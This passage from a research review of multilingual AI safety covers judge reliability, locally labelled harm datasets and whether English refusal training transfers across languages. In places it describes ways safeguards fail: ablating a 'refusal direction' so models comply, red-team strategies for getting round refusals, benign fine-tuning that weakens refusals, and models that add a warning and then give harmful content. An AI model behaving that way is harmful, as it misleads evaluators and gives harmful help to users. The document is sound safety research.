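The amount of text in a language does not explain this order. Japanese came out worst despite its huge supply of text, while Swahili and Malay stayed at or below 5%. The mix of prompts may explain some of it. Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the exercise included them. The Cantonese set had none, which may have made the judge look more reliable in that language.

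The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted such answers, but people rejected them. In a test, this mistake makes a model look safer than it is. It could do more damage in training, because a lab that used the judge to choose preferred answers would teach its model to add a warning and then comply.

LLM judges did better in other studies. For *IndicSafe*, people checked 3,000 of the answers GPT-4o had judged. The average kappa between GPT-4o and the human raters was 0.63 across the languages, only slightly lower than the 0.67 among the raters themselves. Some of the disagreement therefore probably came from answers that are hard for anyone to classify. But a judge can do badly in one language even when its average is good. Akinode and colleagues found that their LLM judge agreed less with native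 speakers in the lower-resource African languages and in less commonly supported scripts.

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that people and an LLM judge agreed on more than 92% of 1,280 samples, averaged over ten languages. This is a raw percentage, so its meaning depends on how many answers were marked safe. An agreement of 92% would give a kappa of 0.75 if people and the judge each marked 80% of the answers as safe, but only 0.16 if each marked 95% as safe.

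Researchers often don't check LLM judges in the languages where they are likely to be weakest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used LLM judges outside English or in several languages. Twenty-three compared the judge's ratings with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. Eight made no such comparison, including three that judged text in low-resource languages. One of those three used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified the choice by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage.

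The record on safety is worse, although only four of the 33 papers dealt with safety or toxicity. Three of those four did not check the judge against anything. The survey covers one large archive of language research up to November 2025, so it leaves out many newer safety papers, including several that used native speakers.

An LLM judge's verdict can also change when only the language changes. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave judges the same content in different languages and treated each language as a separate rater. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters. According to the survey, kappa averaged about 0.3 across 25 languages, and consistency was especially poor in low-resource ones. Larger models and models with more multilingual training were not reliably more consistent.

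A judge can be consistent across languages and still be inaccurate, because it can make the same mistake in every language. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) tested one judge on several multilingual exams. On a reading test, its consistency (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.20 and its accuracy was 63%. On a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, its kappa rose to 0.55 but its accuracy fell to 56%. Neither test was about safety, where agreement on the right answer is harder to reach.

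### When the judge's verdicts become training data

*IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared an LLM judge with two native speakers per item and found better agreement on whether an item was safe or unsafe than on a graded scale. Preference data often requires finer distinctions, since a rater may have to choose between two refusals or two partly helpful answers. An LLM judge that labels Hindi prompts well enough may therefore still rank Hindi answers poorly.

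Reward models learn from preference data to score answers during training, so they can spread a rater's mistakes much further. If a Yoruba rater prefers long answers because the policy was unclear, the reward model may learn to favour length in every Yoruba answer it scores. If developers train the reward model mostly on English ratings, its Yoruba scores will depend largely on how well those judgments carry over to Yoruba. These are inferences from how the method works, and the size of any effect will depend on the model and the language.

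Using several models might help, but few models write well in some low-resource languages. A lab might end up using the same model to write and judge the answers. According to the survey, LLM judges tend to overrate their own text, so human raters would then be the only independent check.

A lab with only two fluent raters has to choose carefully what they read. Vij and colleagues suggest that software could flag borderline cases for people to review, and answers that open with a warning would be obvious candidates. The raters should also see a random sample of everything else, because software that misreads a Telugu idiom with high confidence will not flag the answer as borderline.

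## Whose idea of harm do the labels carry?

Harm labels in non-English safety data often follow a taxonomy first written for another language, even when local speakers apply it. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers adapted the five broad categories of Do-Not-Answer, an English test set, for Chinese and then for Arabic, and it uses the same five for Indonesian. Each team added categories for local harms.

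Reusing an existing list of harm categories saves work and makes results easier to compare across languages, but it can produce labels that are wrong for the place where people will use the model.

### Five ways a label can fail to fit

A translated item can keep its old label after becoming milder or more serious. *SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) collected stereotypes by telephone in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and asked participants to rate how offensive each one was. Interviewers wrote most of the answers down in English, which they noticed was often less offensive than what they had heard, and linguists later translated the answers back into the participant's language. The rating describes the participant's words, but the dataset attaches it to an English sentence that may be milder. Replacing a foreign reference can make an item more serious. *Arabic Dataset for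 LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (Ashraf, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted a Chinese test set for Arabic speakers, and changed a question about the Nanjing Massacre into one about the deaths at Port Said football stadium in Egypt in 2012. The original concerns a foreign army's crimes in 1937, while the new question touches on the conduct of Egypt's own police and so may be much more sensitive there. It still stayed among the dataset's general questions.

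An English list of harm categories may have no category for a local harm. IndoSafety added categories for answers that present supernatural claims as proven science, and for answers that misuse Pancasila, Indonesia's state philosophy, to justify discrimination. A rater with only the English list would have to put these answers in a poorly fitting category such as misinformation, or mark them harmless.

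An imported category may refer to things foreign to the place where it is used. Azmi and colleagues replaced the US Social Security number in translated prompts with the NIK, Indonesia's national identity number. Without that change, a model trained on the prompts could learn to protect a number that hardly any Indonesian has. Other replacements are harder to get right. The team also changed DeShawn, a name associated with Black Americans, to Slamet, a name common among the Javanese, Indonesia's largest ethnic group. If the original prompt tested for bias against a minority, the translated one might no longer do so. Foreign references like these also accounted for some of the cultural mismatches in the Stanford translation study.

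The same word can be an insult in one region and friendly in another. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) give the example of *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a single label for it across the country would be wrong somewhere. Partly because of such words, most of the Hausa tweets they first collected by searching for hateful keywords turned out to be neutral.

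Harmless local expressions can also look dangerous. In Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, people express frustration by talking about jumping onto the metro track. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that human annotators recognised this as exaggeration, but most of the safety classifiers tested flagged it as serious self-harm. Training a classifier to ignore the phrase would not be a good solution, because a few speakers may mean it. The label has to depend on the rest of the conversation.

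### How local are the local datasets?

Local speakers helped build all five datasets in the table below, but their share of the work varied widely. RabakBench is the Singaporean test set from *Lost in Localization*. The table also includes *AraSafe* (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025), which is in Arabic, and *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten African languages.

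| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the items | Who decided the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndoSafety | 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian, 500 of them also in four other varieties | Researchers, translation software and language models, with native speakers editing | Native speakers |
| RabakBench | 1,341 texts in each of four languages | Forum users and language models | Three language models, by majority vote |
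| UbuntuGuard | 2,307 test dialogues | Language models, starting from experts' questions | Language models, using rules written by GPT-5 |
| AraSafe | 12,141 prompts | 110 native speakers | Two Egyptian specialists |
| AfriHate | About 90,400 tweets in 15 languages | Twitter users | Native speakers, three or four per tweet |

AraSafe has the most natural prompts of the four datasets meant for chatbots. Data vendors in Egypt and Syria recruited writers, who produced more than 120,000 prompts in three months on subjects from sport to religion. The researchers labelled a random tenth of the prompts, and about 10% of those were harmful. The two specialists agreed 97% of the time on whether a prompt was harmful, which gives a kappa of about 0.84 if each marked a tenth as harmful. They agreed on the exact category 82% of the time.

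But AraSafe's harm categories, such as violence, privacy violation and illegal activities, would fit an English dataset equally well. Local writers changed what the questions were about, but not the list of harms that raters applied. Some labels are also debatable. The specialists gave the label "safe" to a question about whether it is permissible to sell an organ. The researchers later called this a mistake because the question raises ethical and legal concerns, but someone asking it might only want to know what the law or their religion allows.

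UbuntuGuard took its subjects from questions that African professionals wrote for a project by Google and African universities. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues, 2025) describes how 155 experts, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote 8,091 questions designed to draw unsafe answers. Abdullahi and colleagues gave a selection of the English questions to GPT-5, which wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond to each. Two other models then wrote conversations that obeyed or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated everything into the African languages. The experts therefore chose the problems, but the definition of a harmful answer came from GPT-5. Four volunteers, each a native speaker of a different language, checked 20 translated items apiece.

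UbuntuGuard also includes about 15,000 training entries in the African languages, and these may be much worse than the test items. To save money, the researchers ran their automatic translation check only on the test items. In Igbo, 98 of 388 passed, and in Nyanja, 39 of 144. If the training entries are of similar quality, most of those in Igbo and Nyanja would also fail.

RabakBench relied on people mainly to check the work of language models. Six trained Singlish speakers labelled 50 examples, and the researchers used these to choose three models as labellers. Each model's labels agreed fairly well with the human consensus (kappa of 0.68 to 0.72). GPT-4o mini then translated the Singlish texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and the translations kept the Singlish labels. Language experts rated a sample of the translations, but a good translation can still be more or less offensive to Tamil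 speakers than the original was to Singlish speakers.

AfriHate is a dataset for training and testing hate speech classifiers. The researchers could not find enough annotators on the usual crowdsourcing platforms, so they recruited and trained native speakers, with a language lead to oversee quality. Agreement between annotators, measured with a multi-rater version of kappa, ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. So even native speakers who know the local culture can often disagree about whether a tweet is hateful, merely abusive or neither.

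### Do local items reveal more failures?

IndoSafety allows a rough comparison between translated and locally written prompts. The researchers translated the general prompts from English and edited them. They wrote 321 region-specific prompts by hand and used a language model to expand these to 1,042, and people checked them all. In formal Indonesian, Sailor2, a model built for South-East Asian languages, gave unsafe answers to 57 of 123 region-specific prompts (46%) and 144 of 377 general ones (38%). The region-specific prompts also covered different subjects, and the LLM judge applied different questions to them, so the gap can't be attributed to local authorship alone.

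Specialising in the region did not make models safe. Sailor2 was the least safe of ten models on IndoSafety's main test, answering 36.7% of prompts unsafely, compared with 5.2% for Google's Gemma 2. SahabatAI, built for Indonesian, answered 13.6% of prompts unsafely in formal Indonesian and 34.8% in Sundanese. Colloquial wording mattered less than Mustafa and Wu's review would suggest. The ten models' average unsafe response rate was 13.9% in formal Indonesian and 15.1% in colloquial Indonesian.

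Azmi and colleagues also fine-tuned Sailor2 on 2,014 other IndoSafety prompts, paired with safe answers from GPT-4o. The number of unsafe answers it gave to the 123 region-specific prompts in formal Indonesian fell from 57 to 11. This is evidence about training data, but GPT-4o also graded the results, so the grades may be biased towards answers that resemble its own. The test also contains no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so some of the improvement may be over-refusal.

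Other studies tested classifiers and reported F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful items or flags harmless ones. On RabakBench, the best of 13 classifiers, Qwen3Guard, averaged 82, while the comment-scoring tool Perspective API averaged 28. Amazon's classifier scored 67 in Singlish but less than 1 in Chinese and Tamil, which means it caught almost nothing in those two languages.

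These scores are hard to interpret because 77% of RabakBench's items are harmful. A program that flagged every item would score about 87, higher than any of the 13 classifiers tested, so a high score is poor evidence that a classifier can handle harmless Singlish. The researchers also searched for texts that fooled five particular classifiers and added those texts to the dataset. At least four of those five classifiers were among the 13, which would have lowered their scores.

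UbuntuGuard's results suggest that translating the rules can lower a classifier's scores as much as translating the conversation. DeepSeek-3.1 scored 98 when both were in English, 83 when only the conversations were in African languages, and 81 when the rules were as well. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 95, 81 and 52. Some of the final drop may come from badly translated rules, but a company that wants to apply local rules might do better to write them with local experts and give them to the classifier in English.

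The classifiers and chatbots that Abdullahi and colleagues tested also made slightly more mistakes on subjects that depend on local judgment. In English, the average error rate was 6.5% for politics and government, compared with 5.3% for education.

On AraSafe, GPT-4o scored 89 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the best of the seven smaller models, Qwen3-8B, scored 82. The score is the average of the F1 for harmful prompts and the F1 for harmless ones, so a model that called every prompt safe would score 47. Three of the smaller models scored below 47, including two built for Arabic. Mubarak and colleagues also trained small classifiers on ordinary questions and about 12,000 harmful prompts written by GPT-4o. The best classifier scored 68 on the natural prompts, higher than several chatbots, and the researchers think training on prompts from real people might improve it further.

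AfriHate's labels from native speakers worked well as training data overall. A small model fine-tuned on all 15 languages reached an average F1 of 78, compared with about 71 for GPT-4o with 20 examples in its prompt. But good labels don't help much when there are too few of them. A model trained only on Yoruba data scored 7 on the Yoruba hate category, while GPT-4o scored 53.

Recent safety studies in Arabic show how much a result can depend on the definition of harm and the person or model applying it. For *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026) wrote 801 prompts by hand and had people grade the answers. Most of the seven models failed on about half of the unsafe prompts. In *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), seven models gave unsafe answers to between 0.2% and 4.6% of 500 prompts in Arabic dialects. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts,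 since Abed and colleagues used several strategies to get round refusals. But the grading may also contribute, because an LLM judged the dialect answers and agreed only moderately with a human (a kappa of 0.44).

A single sentence in the instructions can matter too. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper about a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that people checked a sample of answers and found that the grading method of Ashraf and colleagues had produced many false alarms. The Jais 2 team changed one of the judge's questions to correct this. The change may well be an improvement, but a model's developers have an interest in a less strict test.

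### Asking communities what is harmful

Researchers can ask people which harms they encounter instead of starting with a list. Interviewers did this for SAFARI, the stereotype resource by Google and two African organisations, by telephoning 410 people from 56 ethnic groups. They used the telephone because many of the languages are more often spoken than written, and standard keyboards lack some of their letters. The interviews produced 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 African languages.

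Interviewees described harms that a list made elsewhere would probably miss. For example, 128 of the stereotypes involve witchcraft or ritual magic, mostly targeting particular ethnic groups. Interviewees in Ghana often mentioned professions such as nurses and police officers. SAFARI's Swahili part shares only four group names with an earlier stereotype dataset that covered Swahili, and it adds 168 new ones.

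Verma and colleagues then measured how often six models endorsed the stereotypes by linking a group to a trait without evidence. Gemini 3 Pro did so most often, at 36.2% for Kenyan stereotypes in English and 38.8% in Swahili. GPT-4o's rates for South African stereotypes were only 2.5% in English and 3.2% in Zulu. The rate was higher in the African language than in English in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and country. The researchers suggest that some of the low rates in African languages may reflect poor comprehension. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had higher rates than Gemini 2.5 in every country and language.

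A public contest can collect far more material, but it gives less control over what people submit. GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade association, drew its *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from a 2026 challenge it backed on Zindi, a platform for data science competitions. The 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 prompts intended to make models misbehave. After removing near-duplicates and prompts that didn't work reliably, the organisers kept 4,216 as verified tests. Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo account for 78% of them.

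GSMA's announcement gives no scores for any model, so it can't show how safe models are in these languages. The share of submissions the organisers kept doesn't measure how often models responded unsafely, because they also removed prompts for repetition and other faults. Participants wrote the prompts, but language models judged how culturally specific each one was, and those models may miss harms that only local people would notice.

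### Do raters in different countries agree?

When labels differ between languages, we can't tell whether culture or translation caused the difference. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by showing the same English comments to people around the world. They recruited 4,309 raters in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, and asked each to rate 40 comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

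Raters in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different ratings from the others. So if a supplier hired all its raters in one country, its labels could differ systematically from those of a supplier elsewhere, even for the same text. But Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments because earlier raters had disagreed about them, and another 40% because they mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. Raters would probably agree more often about an ordinary mixture of comments. All the raters said they read English well, so they may not be typical of their countries.

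Both country and moral values influenced people's ratings. The researchers measured moral values with a questionnaire that covered care, loyalty and respect for authority, among others. People in the same country can have very different values, so "the Egyptian view" of a comment may be little more than the average of several views.

The study also found a possible problem with using English text to collect opinions. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said about 6% of the time that they did not understand a comment, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China. One would normally expect people reading a second language to have more trouble. Some may have guessed instead of admitting they were unsure, in which case part of the apparent cultural difference would be due to language.

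### Should labels follow local norms?

Supporters of local labels argue that outsiders will miss real harm and punish harmless speech. Abdullahi and colleagues point out that laws and ideas of acceptable behaviour conflict between countries, and want each region to have some sovereignty over the rules. They favour classifiers that take a written policy as input each time they are used, so that a hospital in Ghana and a bank in Kenya could apply different rules without training a new model.

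*Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) describes an Amharic speaker who moderated TikTok videos in languages he did not know. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had complained, and he took it down if many people had reported it. This would make it easy for an organised group to silence someone. Chamisa builds moderation technology, and his examples are not about chatbots, but a rater who labels safety data in an unfamiliar language or culture has the same problem.

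Some harms, however, do not depend on local opinion. Helping someone abuse a child is wrong whatever the local law says. Local norms can also be the source of the harm, as when a government treats criticism as a threat or a majority treats a minority's religion or relationships as indecent. A model trained to follow those norms would help enforce them.

Ashraf and colleagues show how quickly "local" becomes ambiguous. They had an LLM judge grade answers to politically sensitive Arabic questions twice, once from the government's point of view and once from the opposition's. These are its verdicts on three answers about corruption in Lebanon:

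| What the answer did | Government view | Opposition view |
|---|---|---|
| Denied that the government ignores corruption | Safe | Unsafe |
| Gave examples of corruption | Unsafe | Safe |
| Suggested how the government could fight corruption | Safe | Unsafe |

A lab that wanted Lebanese labels would have to decide which Lebanese people to ask. The judge rated the final answer "unsafe" from the opposition's point of view even though the question was harmless, which also suggests that the judge's criteria were too crude.

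IndoSafety's local rules can both protect minorities and restrict speech. They cover discrimination against ethnic groups and followers of local beliefs. They also require models to refuse questions that call for support for regional separatism, and they classify an answer as harmful if it could offend a religion's followers. Applied broadly, these rules could stop a model from explaining why some Papuans want independence or from discussing criticism of a religion. Many Indonesians may support such limits, but a lab that trains on them should know that it is adopting a political position.

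Separate labels for global and local harm are the most practical compromise. The Arabic dataset and IndoSafety separate region-specific items from general ones, and Cohere's Aya red-teaming prompts label each harm as global or local. A lab can then train a model to refuse globally harmful requests in every language and ask people from the country concerned to review the local items. For political questions, it could record the judgments of several groups instead of choosing one. Muhammad and colleagues published each annotator's labels for AfriHate, so others can study the disagreements that a majority vote would hide.

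It is hard to decide which harms count as global. In the datasets from Indonesia and the Arab world, "general" mostly means that the category came from the earlier English or Chinese list. Hate speech is one of these categories, but *aboki* and D3CODE show that people who agree hate speech is harmful can still disagree about which sentences qualify. A better test would be to show the same items to raters in many countries and call a harm global only if most of them recognise it. That would cost more than copying a list, but a lab would need to test only a sample of items in each category.

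## Does safety training in English carry over to other languages?

Safety training in English partly carries over to other languages, most strongly to those the model already knows well. The extent of this cross-lingual transfer matters to anyone buying data, because the safety gap could have two causes. If a model has seen too few safety examples in Latvian, more of them should help. If it understands Latvian too poorly to recognise a harmful request, it first needs to learn more of the language. Bad translation in the tests is probably a smaller factor, since translation quality explained only about 1% of the prompt-specific differences in the Stanford study.

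Tests of finished models can't separate these causes, so better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers choose the language of the training data and then measure how the model responds to test prompts.

### How a refusal can pass from one language to another

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and changes them at each layer. If an English sentence and its Swahili translation produce similar representations, the model may respond to the Swahili sentence as it has learned to respond to the English one.

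Models share some representations across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found that models represent grammatical concepts similarly in very different languages. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) summarises research which found that the first and last layers hold most of the language-specific information, while the middle layers are more shared and lean towards English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) also found this lean in models trained mostly on English, but concluded that the amount of sharing is more nuanced than researchers had thought.

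*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one "direction", a particular way in which many of a chat model's internal numbers change together, largely controls whether the model refuses. Removing this direction made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

These findings suggest that safety training in English teaches a model to connect harmful requests with the refusal direction. By the middle layers, the model represents a harmful request in Italian much like its English version, so the refusal carries over. In a language the model has barely learned, the representation may capture the topic of the request but be too vague for the model to recognize the harm. The model would then try to answer, even though it is still able to refuse.

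### Do languages share one refusal direction?

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested this explanation with 572 harmful English prompts and their machine translations into 13 other languages. It measured compliance, the share of harmful prompts that a model did not refuse. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance was 1.9% in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

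Despite these differences, the direction that the researchers found using English prompts also controlled refusal in the other languages. Directions found using German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. When the researchers disabled any of them, compliance rose to around 90% or more in nearly every language. When they strengthened the English direction in Gemma-2-9B, compliance fell to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. A model therefore doesn't seem to need a separate refusal mechanism for each language.

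Wang and colleagues argue that models fail outside English because they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. English had the highest score on all three models they examined. But the score is poor at predicting how safe a model is in one non-English language compared with another. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, although the model was far less safe in Yoruba. The researchers suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group lies close to the harmless prompts.

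Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Tajik (a close relative of Persian) and Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia). These are the results for the model Qwen2.5-14B:

| Language | Harmful prompts not refused | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
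| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Here the separation score does broadly follow safety. Strengthening the English direction cut compliance from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Many refusals in Bashkir and Tajik came back once the researcher supplied the missing signal, so its absence is at least part of the problem in those languages. But the model still complied with more than 40% of the prompts in both. Directions found using Bashkir or Tajik prompts had little effect in any language, including those two.

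The model was much safer in Belarusian, with about 5 million native speakers, than in Yoruba, with 47 million. Belarusian probably benefits from its similarity to Russian, which has a huge amount of text online.

The results for Bashkir and Tajik call for caution because Ivanova tested only one model, on machine-translated prompts. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian rather than native fluency in Bashkir or Tajik, and was least confident about Bashkir. Nonsense answers can also be counted as compliance.

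### Two early experiments with opposite results

Two training experiments from 2024 seem to contradict each other. Their models and figures are outdated, but the difference between their results still helps explain what carries over from safety training in English to other languages.

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found that training models in English to avoid toxic text carried over strongly to other languages. They trained six models on 24,576 English preference pairs, each with a preferred non-toxic text and a toxic one. Then they gave the models text openings in 17 languages, chosen to provoke toxic writing, and generated 25 continuations of each. After training, the share of openings for which the small multilingual model mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama-3-8B, it fell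 from 64.2% to 20.1%.

The researchers traced the effect in mGPT to 36 of its 196,608 neurons. They found these neurons using English text, but the same ones were active before toxic text in other languages. The English training made them less active in all 17 languages. When the researchers directly reduced the neurons' activity, the average toxicity score fell from 0.175 to 0.032. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) applies a similar idea to harmful requests, with a training method that targets the safety neurons that languages share.

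Transfer was weakest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. To find out why, Li and colleagues measured how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using mGPT's internal representations. Toxicity fell more in languages where this matching succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.73). The correlation accounts for a little over half of the variation between languages, and we would expect it if transfer depends on shared representations.

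However, avoiding toxic language is a different task from refusing a harmful request. A model can learn to avoid insults without recognising that a polite question about chemicals is dangerous. The study also didn't cover any low-resource languages, because its toxicity-scoring tool didn't support them.

*The Language Barrier* found much less benefit from safety training in low-resource languages, even when the training data included them. The researchers machine-translated English preference data and used it to train Llama-2-7B in several languages at once. The table shows harmful answers as a share of relevant answers to harmful test prompts. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian.

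| Version of Llama-2-7B | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Multilingual supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Multilingual reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The original model was almost equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages. The gap appeared during safety training, which helped the high-resource languages more. For reinforcement learning, the reward model was an obvious weak point. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

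The table leaves out irrelevant answers, which were very common. After supervised fine-tuning, about 38% of answers were relevant in the high-resource languages and 28% in the low-resource ones. The model therefore gave harmful answers to roughly 22% of all prompts in the high-resource languages and 20% in the low-resource ones. A Hausa speaker was not noticeably more likely to receive a harmful answer than a speaker of a high-resource language, but a relevant answer in Hausa was more likely to be harmful.

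The paper attributes the problem to a lack of pretraining text in low-resource languages. It argues mainly that the safety data was balanced across languages, so a shortage of examples can't be the cause. But the quality of the examples could still be the cause, because a small translation model produced all the non-English training data, and its Kamba or Igbo may have been too poor to learn from.

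The paper's direct test of pretraining is also weak evidence. The researchers repeated the supervised fine-tuning with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate was 2.4 percentage points lower in both groups, so the extra pretraining helped slightly but did not narrow the gap between them.

### English-only training compared with twelve languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tests the transfer of refusals more directly. Its researchers started with two sizes of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusals. They then used DPO to teach the models to refuse again, with different selections from RefusEU. The full training set had 2,889 preference pairs in each of 12 European languages, and the English-only set had just the 2,889 English pairs. These are the average unsafe response rates on 1,400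 test prompts per language:

| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

"Low-resource" here means Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more text online than Hausa or Igbo.

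Training the 70B model on English data alone removed most of the unsafe answers in these languages, but 2.1% of answers were still unsafe in Polish and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training on all 12 languages lowered the Slovenian rate to 1.5%. Some of that improvement may come from the amount of data, since the full set was 12 times the size of the English one. But the set with six high-resource languages was six times the size and still left an average of 5.2% of answers unsafe. Adding the low-resource languages doubled the data and cut the average to 0.8%, so the language of the examples probably mattered as well as their number.

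The paper reports that training on all 12 languages was best for both model sizes, but its results show this only for the 70B model. On the 8B model, English-only training left fewer unsafe answers in the low-resource languages than training on all 12 did. One reason may be that the English-trained model often replied in English. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe, but it is of little use to someone who can't read English. The paper also found that making smaller models reply in the user's language can make them less safe.

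The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. After training on Latvian, it answered 8.1% of the Latvian test prompts unsafely, compared with 6.2% after training on English. The Latvian-trained model answered 35.0% of the English prompts unsafely. Examples in the user's own language are therefore not always better than English ones. Language models wrote the RefusEU data, and they may have written worse Latvian than English.

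These results may overstate how easily refusals transfer. Both models had received safety training before their refusals were removed, and relearning a behaviour may be easier than learning it for the first time. Every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal, so some of the improvement may be over-refusal.

### Using a model's own English behaviour as the lesson

If a model already refuses harmful requests in English, developers might be able to transfer that behaviour to other languages without supervised answers in any language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* does this by using the same model as both teacher and student. The student is given only a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali. The teacher also gets the English version, with an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's predictions closer to the teacher's,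 word by word, and gives extra weight to the words that matter most for a refusal. The method still needs good translations of the prompts.

The researchers tried it on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training on XSafety prompts in four languages and testing on MultiJail in ten. Llama-3-8B's average failure rate, which counts both unsafe and invalid answers, fell from 21.2% to 2.0%, and Qwen-3-8B's fell from 21.7% to 9.9%. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics held up well, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

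The Swahili results help distinguish a lack of safety training from a lack of language skill. Llama-3-8B's failure rate in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, although Swahili was not among the training languages. The researchers gave the model no extra pretraining in Swahili, so it must already have understood the language well enough to refuse most of the harmful requests.

Qwen-3-8B's combined rate of invalid and unsafe answers in Swahili fell only from 94.9% to 63.8%. But 57.1% of its answers were invalid and just 6.7% were unsafe. The model reasoned safely in English and then failed to write a proper answer in Swahili.

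The method does not require English. With Chinese as the teacher's language, Qwen-3-8B's average failure rate was 10.7%, close to the 9.9% with English. Ready-made refusals worked badly. When the researchers showed the teacher a correct refusal instead of the English prompt and instructions, Llama-3-8B's failure rate was 11.6%, compared with 2.0%, and its score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48 to 19. At least for this method, the model learned more from its own English reasoning than from correct answers it was given.

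The main limitation is that a model has to be safe in English, or another well-supported language, before it can teach itself.

### How harmless training can weaken refusals

A model's safety in a language can also change when developers add no safety data. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 1,000 harmless examples, either in English or translated into one of eight other languages. They evaluated 357 models, counting repeat runs, different settings and the original models. They gave each fine-tuned model 440 harmful test prompts in English and, if it had been trained in another language, the same prompts in that language.

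The effects of fine-tuning varied widely by language and model. English fine-tuning barely changed how often Gemma-3-4B complied with harmful English prompts, but Portuguese fine-tuning made it comply with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese. Hindi fine-tuning raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance from 16.6% to 42.0% in Hindi and from 30.2% to 76.8% in English. For Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi fine-tuning raised compliance from 34.5% to 50.5% in English but lowered it from 23.0% to 13.7% in Hindi.

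Compliance with harmful requests fell in some models, but this was not always an improvement. Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests after most of the fine-tuning, but it also became less willing to answer harmless ones, so the model may simply have got worse.

Changes in general ability did not consistently predict changes in safety, and neither did translation quality, although Irish was an outlier. Native speakers found 17% of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with no more than 2% in any other language. Hawkins and colleagues used fairly aggressive training settings, but compliance also rose in Gemma-3-1B when they used milder ones. The main experiments stopped at 4 billion parameters, and larger models may be more stable.

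Developers should repeat safety tests in each language after any further training. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless Portuguese text to improve its customer service could weaken the model's refusals in Portuguese and see no change in its English test results.

### What safety data can fix

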